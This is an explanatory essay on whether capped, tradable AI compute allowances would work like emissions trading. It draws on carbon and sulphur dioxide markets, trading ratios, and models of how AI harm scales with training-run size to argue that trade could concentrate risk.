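# Why AI compute differs from pollution as a tradable capped commodity

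## How does emissions trading work, and what would a tradable compute allowance be?

In emissions trading, also called cap-and-trade, a government limits the total that a group of polluters may emit, divides that total into allowances, and lets the polluters buy and sell them. The best-known example is the European Union's market for carbon dioxide allowances, which opened in 2005. In early 2026 a few writers proposed a similar limit on total computing power for artificial intelligence, split into allowances that companies could trade. Whether the idea carries over depends on a condition that carbon dioxide meets but computing power may not.

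### Cap, allocation, trade, surrender

The regulator sets a cap on total emissions and issues enough allowances to match it. Each allowance lets its holder emit one unit one time. In the EU system, according to the European Commission, a unit is one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas, and the cap shrinks every year.

Companies get their allowances at auction or for free. Free allocation usually follows one of two formulas. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) describes both before adapting the idea to AI. Under grandfathering, a firm receives allowances for a fraction of its past emissions. Under benchmarking, it receives allowances equal to its output multiplied by a standard emission rate, so a steelmaker that emits less per tonne of steel than the standard has allowances left over. In theory, the choice of formula determines who gets the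 money but has little effect on who emits, because whoever values an allowance most will buy it. The same would hold for compute, so allowances split evenly at the start would not stay evenly spread.

After each year, every company reports its emissions and surrenders one allowance per tonne. A company that surrenders too few pays a penalty. DEHSt's *Understanding the European Emissions Trading System*, a guide from Germany's emissions trading authority, gives the rate as €100 per missing tonne plus inflation, or about €121 for 2022. Buying an allowance is cheaper than paying the penalty. One cost €72.85 on 10 April 2026, according to S&P Global's *European carbon prices hover near Eur73/mt as policy jitters ease* (2026).

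Companies can also save spare allowances for later years, which is called banking. The European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) reports a surplus of about 1.02 billion allowances, enough to trigger an automatic reserve that will hold back about 190 million from auctions between September 2026 and August 2027. With banking, the cap limits total emissions over many years, but emissions in any one year can exceed the allowances issued that year.

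### Two factories

Take two factories, A and B, that each emit 100 tonnes a year. The government wants to cut the total from 200 tonnes to 120, so it gives each factory 60 allowances. Each must now cut 40 tonnes or buy allowances from the other.

Each additional tonne costs more to cut than the last. At factory A, the tenth tonne costs about €10 to cut and the fortieth about €40. At factory B, each tonne costs three times as much as it does at A. If the factories cannot trade, each cuts its 40 tonnes, and B pays about €120 for its last one. A could cut one more for about €41, so at any price between €41 and €120, both gain if A cuts the extra tonne and sells B the allowance. They keep trading until cutting one more tonne would cost them both the same. This happens at about €60, when A has cut 60 tonnes and B has cut 20.

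| | No trade | Trade at €60 |
|---|---|---|
| Tonnes A cuts | 40 | 60 |
| Tonnes B cuts | 40 | 20 |
| Total emissions (tonnes) | 120 | 120 |
| A's spending on cuts | €800 | €1,800 |
| B's spending on cuts | €2,400 | €600 |
| Payment from B to A | none | €1,200 |
| A's net cost | €800 | €600 |
| B's net cost | €2,400 | €1,800 |
| Combined cost | €3,200 | €2,400 |

The combined cost falls by a quarter, both factories are better off, and the total stays at 120 tonnes. Most of the economic case for trading permits is that it achieves this without the government needing to know how much it would cost either factory to cut emissions.

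### The condition that makes trade safe

The trade also moved pollution. B now emits 80 tonnes and A emits 40, where each would otherwise have emitted 60. This is harmless only if harm depends solely on total emissions. In that case, the harm can be written as *H*(*a* + *b*), where *a* is A's emissions and *b* is B's. Moving a tonne from one factory to the other leaves the sum unchanged, so the harm is unchanged too. In economists' terms, marginal harm, the extra harm from one more unit, must be equal for every emitter.

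The condition is only that, at any given total, a tonne from A and a tonne from B do equal damage. The millionth tonne can still do much more damage than the first, which is a reason to set a lower cap but not an objection to trading under whatever cap the government chooses.

When the condition fails, the extra damage from a trade can exceed the savings. In the example, trade moves 20 tonnes and saves €800, or €40 per tonne. If a tonne from B did over €40 more damage than a tonne from A, the trade would leave society worse off, even though both factories profited and emissions stayed within the cap.

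Carbon dioxide meets the condition about as well as any pollutant could, because it spreads through the whole atmosphere. A tonne from a Polish power station and a tonne from a Portuguese cement works add equally to warming. Economists call such a substance a uniformly mixed pollutant. The EU carbon market now covers power generation, heavy industry, aviation and shipping. The European Commission's *The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)* reports that covered emissions have fallen by more than 50% since 2005. The Commission's *Climate Action Progress Report 2026* reports a further 2% drop in 2025 and €43.2 billion in auction revenue that year. The market caused only part of the decline since 2005; estimates of its own effect over particular periods are closer to 10%.

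A cap can be useless even when trading allowances is safe. In the EU's pilot phase, from 2005 to 2007, governments had no reliable emissions data, so they set caps from estimates and issued more allowances than companies needed. According to the European Commission, the price fell to zero in 2007. Trading had done no damage, but by then the cap gave companies no reason to cut emissions. A first cap on compute could easily be set too high as well, since outsiders know even less about how much compute AI companies use.

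### Compute

Compute here means the computing work used to train, run and experiment on AI systems. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second. The *compute governance literature review*, a forum post, warns that people use "compute" for both the amount of work and its speed.

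A training run produces one AI model. Software feeds the model data and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its outputs. Bornstein and Bedi put the largest runs at close to 10²⁷ (a one followed by 27 zeros) floating-point operations, or FLOP, although the figure relies on outside estimates and may be too high.

Inference means running a trained model, for example to answer a user's question. Each answer takes little compute, but there are a great many of them. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that a typical query to a model with half a trillion parameters takes 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. They attribute 2.5 billion queries a day to OpenAI, which at that rate would take roughly 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, in the same range as the largest training runs. A cap on training alone would therefore leave out a great deal of compute.

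Nearly all of this work happens on specialised chips. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, costs about $30,000 and might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on a large training job. At that rate, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy about 290,000 of these chips for 100 days. The chips would cost nearly $9 billion and draw around 200 megawatts, excluding cooling.

Those figures largely explain why regulators like compute as a means of controlling AI. An algorithm fits on a memory stick and data costs almost nothing to copy, but a few hundred thousand chips fill buildings, need a large grid connection, and come from a handful of suppliers. An inspector can count them, and few companies can afford them. Compute is also somewhat related to danger, because more of it has generally produced more capable models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that more capable models are likely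 to have dangerous abilities that nobody has yet observed. Some laws already attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute.

### What would the allowance allow?

A compute allowance would be a permit to use chips, which a developer would need in addition to the chips themselves. Salmon (2025), in *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute*, argues for trading compute itself, as traders do with oil, to fuel the growth of AI. A market in allowances would be additional to any such market and would have the opposite purpose of limiting the total amount of compute used.

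Unlike carbon, compute has no obvious unit for allowances, and the choice of unit changes what the cap limits. Suppose a regulator wants to hold an industry to about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year. If everyone used H100s at the speed assumed above, the regulator could issue allowances for that many FLOP, for a billion chip-hours, or for about 114,000 chips running day and night. These caps would be equivalent at first but would later allow different amounts of compute.

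Allowances in FLOP limit the number of operations performed, whatever the hardware. Those operations are difficult to measure because the regulator would need trustworthy records from inside data centres and would have to decide what counts as one operation. An H100, for example, performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Even the chip's rated speed can cause confusion. Bornstein and Bedi quote 133.8 trillion operations per second, while Nvidia rates the matrix units that do most AI work at about 990 trillion.

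Chip-hours are simpler to meter, and cloud companies already bill by them. But if a chip three times as fast comes out, the same billion chip-hours yields 4.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The computation allowed under the cap then triples without any decision by the regulator, unless the rules count each hour on a newer chip more heavily.

Allowances for chips held would be the easiest to check, because inspectors could count the chips. They would limit capacity but not how it is used, so an owner could use every chip for one enormous training run or for millions of small tasks. Faster chips would loosen this cap too. The rules would also have to specify whether the allowance belongs to the company that owns the chips or the one that rents them, since many AI developers rent.

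Allowances could also be measured in electrical power. Bornstein and Bedi propose issuing them in megawatts. They would cover only inference, because they think a cap on development would damage research. The unit suits their aims of lowering emissions and giving small companies a better chance, but it would not hold compute to a fixed total. A company that halves its energy use per FLOP gets twice the computing from each allowance. Their formula also hands out allowances in proportion to the FLOP a company already uses, so the supply of allowances would grow with the industry.

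Of these units, FLOP per year is the closest to what the legal thresholds measure and the easiest to compare with tonnes of carbon dioxide. But while carbon dioxide emitted in 2035 will be the same gas as today's, better training methods mean that a given number of FLOP produces a more capable model each year. A fixed cap on compute would therefore allow increasingly capable models.

### Where the analogy could break

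No compute trading system exists, though some have been proposed. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026), for example, proposes capping the compute available for high-stakes training runs. Because there is no record of prices, trades or violations, any judgement has to draw on economic theory, markets and treaties built for other things, and what people currently know about where AI risk comes from.

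Suppose ten developers each hold allowances for 10²⁶ FLOP a year, and nine of them sell everything to the tenth. The total is still 10²⁷ FLOP, and in a carbon market only the total would matter. But the buyer of compute allowances can now carry out a training run ten times larger than any of the ten could have done with its own allowance, and possibly larger than anyone has attempted before. If the risk from AI comes mainly from the largest single runs, the trade has increased that risk without changing the total the regulator set.

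It also matters which of the ten developers buys the allowances. A tonne of emissions has the same effect on the atmosphere whether the company that emits it is careful or reckless. With compute, the buyer might have the best safety practices of the ten or the worst, and it might be a state with military plans for the result. The price of an allowance would reflect what the buyer expects to gain from using it, and there is no obvious reason why the developer that expects to gain most would endanger others least.

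## What happens to permit trading when it matters where a tonne is emitted?

Economists faced a version of this problem decades before anyone proposed trading compute. Sulphur dioxide from a coal-fired power station turns into fine particles that people downwind breathe in, so a tonne kills more people if it drifts over a city than over a desert. Economists call such pollutants, which also include nitrogen oxides and soot, non-uniformly mixed. Even when a cap limits total emissions, trades can move them upwind of more people.

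### Licences for concentrations

Montgomery (1972), in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*, showed how a permit market could work when the location of emissions matters. His model has polluters, or sources, at fixed places, and receptor points where the government wants to limit the concentration of pollution in the air. For each source and receptor, a transfer coefficient gives the amount that one tonne from the source adds to the concentration at the receptor. Distance, weather and chimney height affect this coefficient, which the regulator estimates with a computer model of the air.

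At any one receptor, the concentration is *q* = *d*₁*e*₁ + *d*₂*e*₂ + …, where *e*₁ is the first source's emissions and *d*₁ is its transfer coefficient for that receptor. Each receptor has its own coefficients and limit. The problem is to keep the concentration at every receptor within its limit while spending as little as possible on cutting emissions.

One of the two kinds of licence Montgomery analysed, the pollution licence, lets its holder add one unit to the concentration at one receptor. A plant whose smoke reaches five towns needs licences for all five. The number it needs for each town is its emissions multiplied by its coefficient there, which is how much each tonne adds to the town's concentration. A licence therefore covers fewer tonnes from a source that has a greater effect on the receptor, as Tietenberg explains in *The Evolution of Emissions Trading*. Montgomery proved that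 a competitive market in these licences has an equilibrium that meets every limit at the lowest possible cost. This is true however the government initially distributes the licences, and the government doesn't need to know what it costs anyone to cut emissions. Pollution licences therefore keep the main advantages of a carbon market, but they require a separate market for each receptor.

An emission licence is simpler for firms because it is just a right to emit a certain number of tonnes. To protect the air, Montgomery added a condition that no trade may raise the concentration at any receptor. Krupnick, Oates and Van de Verg (1983) show in *On Marketable Air-Pollution Permits* that this condition can make firms spend more than is needed to meet the limits. If the initial allocation leaves the air in one town cleaner than its limit requires, trades can never use up that slack, even if the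 cheapest solution would. The market is certain to reach the lowest cost only if the initial allocation puts every receptor exactly at its limit. With two plants and three towns, two emission figures would have to satisfy three equations at once, which would happen only by coincidence.

### The two factories again

In the earlier example, cutting emissions costs three times as much at factory B as at factory A. Each starts with 60 allowances, and under one-for-one trading A sells 20 to B. Now suppose a tonne from A does €30 of harm, while a tonne from B does €90 because B is upwind of a town.

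| | No trade | One-for-one trade |
|---|---|---|
| A's emissions (tonnes) | 60 | 40 |
| B's emissions (tonnes) | 60 | 80 |
| Cost of cuts | €3,200 | €2,400 |
| Harm | €7,200 | €8,400 |
| Cost plus harm | €10,400 | €10,800 |

The trade saves €800 and does €1,200 of extra harm, which neither factory pays for.

A one-for-one market fails here because factories A and B face the same permit price, so each cuts emissions until preventing another tonne would cost more than a permit. Preventing a tonne at B is worth three times as much as preventing one at A, so B should keep cutting until its last tonne costs three times as much to prevent as A's.

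A trading ratio can prevent the harmful trade. Suppose B must buy three of A's allowances for every extra tonne it emits. If each starts with 60 allowances, B would save about €120 by cutting one tonne less, but A would have to spend about €125 on cutting three more tonnes to free the allowances. A's cost exceeds B's saving, so they do not trade.

Useful trades can still happen at this ratio. If the government had given 90 allowances to A and 50 to B, the harm would also be €7,200, but B's last tonne of cuts would cost about €150 and A's only €10. A would sell B 30 allowances, which would let B emit 10 more tonnes, and both would end up at 60 tonnes, as before. The cost of cuts would fall from €3,800 to €3,200. Trading at the ratio holds harm constant but lets total emissions vary, so the harm would stay at €7,200 while emissions fell from 140 tonnes to 120.

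If the factories' positions had been reversed, with A upwind of the town, the same one-for-one sale of 20 allowances would have reduced the harm by €1,200. The effect of one-for-one trading therefore depends heavily on whether the firms that find it expensive to cut emissions are also the ones that do the most harm.

### What each remedy costs

If a pollutant mixes perfectly, every source has the same coefficient and all these schemes become one market with one-for-one trading. Krupnick and colleagues give the example of chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer. For other pollutants, someone has to bear the cost of accounting for location.

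With a separate market for each receptor, most of the burden falls on firms. Each firm has to assemble a portfolio of licences and might buy in one market while selling in another. The receptors also become hard to move once people own licences tied to them, which is a problem if trading lets pollution build up between receptors, where no limit applies.

Krupnick and colleagues preferred a system of pollution offsets, in which firms may trade emission permits as long as the trade does not push any receptor over its limit. Unlike Montgomery's condition, this lets the air get worse in places where pollution is below the limit. The regulator runs each proposed trade through its air model and can check as many locations as it likes, so there is no need for a separate market for each receptor. Krupnick and colleagues showed that firms run out of profitable trades only when they have reached the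 cheapest way of meeting the limits, whatever the initial allocation. They did not prove that a set of market prices would lead firms to that outcome.

Offsets involve a regulator in every sale, which can make trading less effective. From 1976, the US Environmental Protection Agency let new factories open in areas with bad air if they bought credits from existing ones for 120% of the emissions they would add. The agency later widened the scheme, but officials generally approved trades case by case, and Tietenberg reports that the resulting transaction costs limited how much the scheme achieved.

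Zones are easier to use. Firms trade one-for-one inside a zone and cannot trade across its boundary. But the regulator has to decide how many permits each zone gets, and to choose well it must know how much it would cost each plant to cut emissions. Trading was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. The best allocation among zones also changes whenever a plant opens, closes or grows. Large zones group sources with different effects, while small ones may have too few traders for a working market.

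Trading ratios keep everyone in one market. Muller and Mendelsohn (2009), in *Efficient Pollution Regulation*, propose setting the ratio between any two sources by their marginal harm, as in the factory example. In their 2007 draft, *Efficient Pollution Regulations*, every permitted trade satisfies *h*₁Δ*e*₁ + *h*₂Δ*e*₂ = 0, where *h* is a source's harm per tonne and Δ*e* is the change in its emissions. Trades therefore leave total harm at the level the regulator set. If that level is correct, each firm cuts emissions until cutting the last tonne costs as much as the harm avoided.

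The regulator must know *h* for every source, which for a long time wasn't possible. Muller and Mendelsohn estimated it for nearly 10,000 sources in the United States. They used a model that traces emissions through the air to the people who breathe them, then to deaths, illness and smaller losses such as damaged crops, all valued in dollars. They calculated total damage for 2002, added one ton of one pollutant at one source, and calculated the total again. The difference is that source's marginal harm for that pollutant. Repeating this for every source and six pollutants took about 60,000 runs.

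The harm done by a ton of pollution varies widely from place to place. In a 2010 summary for the Cato Institute, Muller and Mendelsohn calculate that cutting 50 tons of sulphur dioxide in rural Klamath County, Oregon, would offset one ton emitted in Hudson County, New Jersey, just upwind of New York City. For fine particles, the ratio between the most and least harmful places is about 170 to 1. They estimate that trading at such ratios in the US sulphur market would have been worth $310 million to $940 million a year. Fraas and Lutter (2012), in a comment on *Efficient Pollution Regulation*, reply that damage estimates for individual sources are not ready for use in regulation, and that badly estimated ratios can also cause losses.

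A regulator could also let permits trade one-for-one and set the cap low enough to protect the worst-affected place. *Tradeable Permits for Pollution Control when Emission Location Matters* (Tietenberg, 1995) collects simulations of the cost. For sulphates in Los Angeles, this approach would cost only 7% more than the cheapest way of reaching the same air quality, but for nitrogen dioxide in Chicago it would cost 34 times as much as the cheapest way and more than twice as much as ordinary regulation without trading.

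The layout of the sources explains much of the range. If a few big plants surround the most polluted receptor, the cap has to be tight enough to force deep cuts from them. That raises the permit price everywhere, so distant plants make expensive cuts that barely reduce pollution at that receptor. Where sources are spread more evenly, ignoring location can be sensible. Krupnick and colleagues cite a study of Oregon's Willamette River in which one-for-one trading raised costs only slightly, perhaps by less than a more elaborate system would have cost to run.

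### Sulphur dioxide in 2002

The US Acid Rain Program is the best-known test of one-for-one trading in a pollutant that does not mix evenly. It began in 1995 with the 110 dirtiest coal-fired power plants, and from 2000 it covered all but the smallest fossil-fuel generating units. A plant in Ohio could buy an allowance from a plant in Wyoming and emit one more ton. Plants still had to meet federal and state limits on local pollution, however many allowances they bought.

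*The impact of trading on the costs and benefits of the Acid Rain Program* (Chan, Chupp and colleagues, 2017) makes two comparisons for 2002 that at first seem to contradict each other.

Chan and colleagues studied 761 older coal-fired units. They estimated what would have happened if the government had imposed the same maximum emission rate on all of them, at a level that kept their combined emissions unchanged. Compliance cost about $200 million less under trading (in 1995 dollars), a saving equal to roughly a fifth of what these units spent on it. Health damage was also $170 million lower under trading, a difference of only 0.2%, or 25 deaths.

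The other comparison covers every unit in the programme. It compares actual emissions with a case without trading, in which each unit emits only what its own allowances permit, including any saved allowances it used that year. Total emissions are 10.2 million tons in both cases. Health damage was $2.1 billion (1.8%) higher with trading, with an estimated 386 additional deaths.

In an earlier working-paper version of their article, Chan and colleagues put the extra damage at $2.4 billion in 2000 dollars. US consumer prices rose by about 13% between 1995 and 2000, so the published estimate, in 1995 dollars, is nearly the same after adjusting for inflation. The estimated cost saving fell from $240 million in the working paper to $200 million in the published article, both in 1995 dollars.

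The two comparisons disagree because of where the 761 units got their allowances. These units emitted about 7 million tons in 2002, some 2 million more than their allocation for the year, and they bought allowances for about two-thirds of the difference from other units. Under the uniform standard, the 761 units still emit all 7 million tons. The tons are only distributed differently among them, and they have large populations downwind in either case. Both sides of that comparison include the harm from bringing in outside allowances, so it cancels out. In the no-trade case, the sellers emit the purchased tons instead. Many sellers were in thinly populated areas west of the Mississippi, while the buyers were mostly in the Midwest and East.

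Chan and colleagues point out that subtracting the $200 million saving from the $2.1 billion in damage would not show that the market failed. The saving covers only 761 units, while the damage covers all of them. The saving is also a minimum, since it leaves out the benefits of banking. Henry, Muller and Mendelsohn (2011) are more critical in *The social cost of trading*. They think it is unclear whether the programme was more efficient than comparable regulation without trading.

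The estimate of extra damage falls to $750 million if each death counts as a loss of $2 million instead of $6 million, and rises to $3.4 billion if fine particles are as deadly as some experts think. Trading increased the damage in every version that Chan and colleagues tried. The comparison with the no-trade case may even understate the extra damage. Many of the sellers were newer coal plants, which earlier rules had already pushed well below the programme's target emission rate. Without a market, they would probably have left some allowances unused, and total emissions would have been below 10.2 million tons.

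Allowances moved east, as they had moved to factory B, because cutting a ton of emissions cost more there. Most low-sulphur coal comes from western mines, and hauling it to eastern plants is expensive. The East also has more people, so the plants with the most to gain from buying allowances tended to be those whose emissions did the most harm.

The government had considered location before it settled on one-for-one trading. According to Tietenberg, modelling before the launch suggested that the cuts would fall in the same areas that a more complicated system would have targeted, so the extra complexity did not seem worthwhile. But the programme was originally meant to protect lakes, soils and forests from acid, and research showed only later how large the health benefits of cutting sulphur dioxide were. A trading ratio calculated in 1990 to protect lakes might have been poorly suited to protecting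 people's health.

### Hot spots in Los Angeles

A hot spot is a place where trading lets a pollutant become more concentrated than in the surrounding area. Tietenberg describes simulations in which trades caused violations of air-quality standards that ordinary regulation would have met, so the danger is real in principle. Campaigners have worried most about poor and minority neighbourhoods, where a factory might buy allowances year after year instead of cutting its emissions.

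Much of the evidence comes from RECLAIM, a market for nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide that opened in the Los Angeles area in 1994. *What Do Emissions Markets Deliver and to Whom?* (Fowlie, Holland and Mansur, 2012) matched plants in the nitrogen oxides market with similar Californian plants outside it, all in areas that failed air-quality standards. Emissions at the RECLAIM plants fell by an average of 20% relative to the others (24% in the 2009 working paper). The changes did not differ significantly with the income or ethnic make-up of the neighbourhood, so the study did not find the feared concentration of pollution in poor or minority areas.

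Grainger and Ruangmas, in *Who Wins from Emissions Trading?*, object that such results rest on unrealistic assumptions about where pollution goes. Researchers have usually assumed that the people who breathe a plant's emissions are those living near it, but the wind may carry most of the pollution elsewhere. Grainger and Ruangmas instead used a model of how the pollution spreads. Their criticism is fair, since we can infer little about exposure from an emissions figure without a transfer coefficient.

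The RECLAIM study looked at demographic patterns, so it could have missed a hot spot in a rich neighbourhood, and emissions may have risen at some plants even though they fell by 20% on average. Still, it is somewhat reassuring that trading within one metropolitan area, under a cap that reduced total emissions, did not systematically push pollution towards the people campaigners were worried about. Sulphur allowances, by contrast, could move across a continent, between places with far greater differences in population.

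### Why a fixed ratio can work

All the remedies rely on a source's harm per tonne staying the same when firms trade allowances. A plant's transfer coefficients depend on its location, its chimney and the weather. These can change if the plant installs new equipment, and the harm can grow if more people move in downwind, but a regulator can update its figures when either happens.

Buying allowances does not itself change the coefficients. For the two factories, total harm is €30 × *a* + €90 × *b*, where *a* and *b* are their emissions, and the €90 is the same whether B holds 60 allowances or 100. The regulator can therefore calculate the three-to-one ratio before the market opens and still use it after many trades. A power station in Ohio that buys 10,000 allowances still emits from the same place, and in Montgomery's model its last extra ton adds as much to the pollution in each town as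 its first.

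## What happens when harm depends on the size of each run?

The three-to-one ratio worked for the two factories because trading did not change the harm per tonne at either one. This may not hold for compute, because one large training run may be more dangerous than several small ones that use the same total compute. If so, the harm from an extra unit depends on the size of the run it goes into. A developer that buys allowances can make its run bigger, so the trade changes how much harm the next unit does.

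### The harm function

Let *c* be the compute that goes into one training run, and let *h*(*c*) be the expected harm from that run: the damage of each possible outcome, multiplied by its probability and added up. Total harm from several runs is then

*H* = *h*(*c*₁) + *h*(*c*₂) + … + *h*(*c*ₙ)

The aggregate cap fixes the sum of the *c*s, and trade can only change how developers divide it. For simplicity, assume that all developers are equally careful and that each puts all its compute into a single run.

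When a trade moves a little compute from a smaller run to a larger one, the smaller run becomes less harmful and the larger one more harmful, each in proportion to its marginal harm. Total harm rises if the larger run has the higher marginal harm and falls if the smaller run does, which depends on the shape of *h*.

If harm *h* is linear in a run's compute, each extra unit of compute adds the same harm whatever the run's size. Moving compute from one run to another then leaves total harm unchanged, so compute can be traded as safely as carbon dioxide.

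If *h* is convex, each further unit of compute in a run does more harm than the one before, so moving compute to a larger run raises total harm. Road wear works this way. By an engineers' rule of thumb, damage to a road rises with the fourth power of the load on an axle, so doubling the load on each axle makes it do 16 times the damage. A haulier that carries the same total weight on half as many axles therefore does eight times the damage.

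If *h* is concave, each additional unit of compute in a run adds less harm than the one before. This could happen if the main danger were theft of a powerful model, and each additional model gave thieves another target, however much compute had gone into it. Moving compute from a smaller run to a larger one would then lower total harm.

The same holds for bigger rearrangements. Suppose some trades leave total compute unchanged, and afterwards the largest run is at least as big as the largest before, the two largest together are at least as big as the two largest before, and so on down the list. Total harm then cannot fall if *h* is convex and cannot rise if *h* is concave.

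If large developers sold to small ones, the effect would reverse, and trade would reduce harm under a convex *h*. So convexity is a reason to worry about trading only if compute tends to flow towards the largest runs.

### Ten units

In the earlier example, ten developers each held allowances for 10²⁶ FLOP, and nine of them sold all their allowances to the tenth. We can measure compute in units of 10²⁶ FLOP and model the harm from a run of *c* units as *h*(*c*) = *c*ᵃ. This function is linear when *a* is 1, convex when *a* is greater than 1, and concave when *a* is between 0 and 1. A one-unit run does one unit of harm whatever the value of *a*.

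| How developers use ten units | Harm if *a* = 0.5 | Harm if *a* = 1 | Harm if *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten runs of one unit | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Five runs of two units | 7.1 | 10 | 20 |
| Two runs of five units | 4.5 | 10 | 50 |
| One run of ten units | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |

Merging *n* equal runs into one multiplies the harm by *n*ᵃ⁻¹. Merging the ten developers' runs would therefore increase harm tenfold if *a* is 2 and reduce it by about two-thirds if *a* is 0.5. With a hundred equal developers, the same values of *a* would give a hundredfold increase and a 90% reduction.

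The real curve relating harm to run size need not have a single exponent. Suppose runs below five units of compute were harmless, and any run of five or more did 10 units of harm because it produced a model with some dangerous ability. With ten units of compute in total, ten one-unit runs would do no harm, one ten-unit run would do 10 units of harm, and two five-unit runs would do 20. Partial concentration would then be the worst outcome, and a trade that took the industry from two large runs to one would reduce harm.

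### When only the largest run counts

If *a* is 2, the ten runs of one unit in the ten-unit table do as much harm together as a single run of about 3.2 units, since 3.2 squared is about 10. If *a* is 10, they do as much harm as a single run of only 1.26 units. The higher the exponent, the smaller the increase in the first run's size that would do as much harm as adding the other nine runs.

Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, use the same arithmetic for contributions to a shared good. They raise each contribution to a power, add the results and take the matching root. An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary sum, and as the exponent grows, the result approaches the largest contribution.

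In that limit, only the largest run matters, and marginal harm is zero for every other run. Suppose four developers have runs of four, three, two and one units. If the smallest sells its unit to the developer with two, harm does not change. If it sells to the developer with four, the largest run grows to five and harm rises. Whether selling the same allowance increases harm therefore depends on how much the buyer already has.

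An aggregate cap does little to limit harm in this case. The regulator could cancel the allowances of the three smaller developers, cutting total compute from ten units to four, without reducing the harm. The original cap does stop any run from exceeding ten units, because there are no more allowances to buy, but that limit is two and a half times the size of the largest current run.

### Sums, weakest links and best shots

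A public good, such as flood protection, benefits everyone at once, and nobody can be shut out of it. Economists had usually taken the amount available to be the sum of what people contribute, but in 1983 Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that other rules are possible. With a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution sets the amount for everyone, and with a best-shot good the largest does. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the rules with a city's defences. The strength of a wall may depend on the combined work of its builders (summation) or on its lowest point (weakest link). If the city has several walls, perhaps only the highest matters (best shot).

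Hirshleifer (1985) expresses the rules in one formula in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to the original article. The formula is a weighted sum in which each contribution's weight depends on its rank by size. Setting every weight to 1 gives the ordinary sum. A weight of 1 on the smallest contribution and 0 on the rest makes the good weakest-link, while putting all the weight on the largest makes it best-shot. Other weights describe mixtures, such as a danger in which the largest run counts fully and the second largest counts half.

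Each rule fits a different view of the danger from AI. Summation suits harms that grow with the amount of AI in use, such as electricity consumption, so it is reasonable for Bornstein and Bedi's scheme, which aims partly to cut emissions. The best-shot rule suits the view that new dangerous abilities appear first in whichever model used the most compute. The name is awkward because Hirshleifer had something desirable in mind, but the mathematics is the same when the largest contribution determines the harm.

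The weakest-link rule fits the view that the world is only as safe as its least careful developer. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) compares AI safety with disease control, where an outbreak in one place can spread everywhere. On this view, what matters is how careful each developer is, whatever the size of its runs. Varian shows that a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more people join it, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds effort very burdensome. The weakest-link view therefore gives some reason to prefer few developers, but if all developers were identical, their number would make no difference.

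The rule also assumes that nobody can protect themselves separately. Hirshleifer's example was a low-lying island where each resident builds a stretch of sea wall and the lowest stretch determines whether everyone floods. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, objects that a resident could wall in their own land instead. On a square island split between two people, that takes only 50% more wall than defending one's own share of the coast. For AI, the equivalent might be good defences against cyberattacks or engineered diseases. The better a country's defences, the less its safety would depend on the most careless developer abroad.

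Blomquist and colleagues also apply the best-shot rule to safety research. A breakthrough in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system behaves as specified, would need to happen only once for everyone to use it. They see this as a reason to concentrate resources on such problems. If that research needs a lot of compute, concentrating compute could increase both the largest danger and the best protection against it, and the function *h* would have to include both effects.

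### Why no fixed ratio works

If *h* is convex, trading changes the harm per unit at each developer, so even perfect measurements of it could not set a lasting trading ratio. Suppose two equally careful developers, A and B, have five units each, and harm is *c*². At the start, an extra unit does as much harm at A as at B, so the correct ratio is one for one. B then buys A's allowances one at a time.

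| A's units | B's units | Total harm | Marginal harm at B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 50 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 52 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 7 | 58 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 8 | 68 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 9 | 82 | 9.0 |

By the time B holds nine units, the correct ratio is nine to one, although the only change is how much compute each developer holds. The first sale adds two units of harm and the fourth adds 14.

Cornes and Hartley's formula separates this problem from that of location. In it, each contributor has a fixed weight *b* as well as the shared exponent. Applied to compute, the correct ratio between developers 1 and 2 is

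(*b*₂ / *b*₁) × (*c*₂ / *c*₁)ᵃ⁻¹

The first part stays fixed, like the factories' ratio. The second part equals 1 if *a* is 1, but otherwise it changes with every trade.

A regulator could recalculate the ratio before each sale, much as officials had to approve pollution offsets case by case. It would also need to know what the buyer planned to do, because holding the allowances makes a large run possible but not certain. A developer with nine units could instead carry out nine small runs, which would do no more harm than nine developers with one unit each.

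A charge on each run could avoid recalculation if it rose with the run's size. Suppose a unit of harm costs society €10 million and harm is again *c*². A developer would pay €10 million for a one-unit run, €100 million for ten of them, and €1 billion for a single ten-unit run. The developer would therefore choose the large run only if it was worth at least €900 million more than the ten small ones. The charge would also give the right incentive however often compute changed hands, because it depends on the run and not on the history of the allowances.

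When harm grows faster than compute, ordinary allowances cannot charge every developer for the harm each run does, because all allowances sell at the same price and a ten-unit run needs as many as ten one-unit runs. Suppose a one-unit run does €10 million of harm and a ten-unit run does €1 billion. At €10 million per allowance, the developer of the large run would pay for only a tenth of its harm. At €100 million, that developer would pay for all of it, but developers of small runs would pay ten times too much. Tightening the cap would raise the price without correcting this mismatch. The regulator could instead require more allowances per unit of compute for larger runs. The number of allowances would then no longer fix total compute, and developers would gain by reporting one large run as several small ones.

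### Many runs, many chances

Concentration can also make things safer. If each of *n* runs has an independent chance *p* of causing a disaster, the chance of getting through all of them safely is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

which rises with every additional run.

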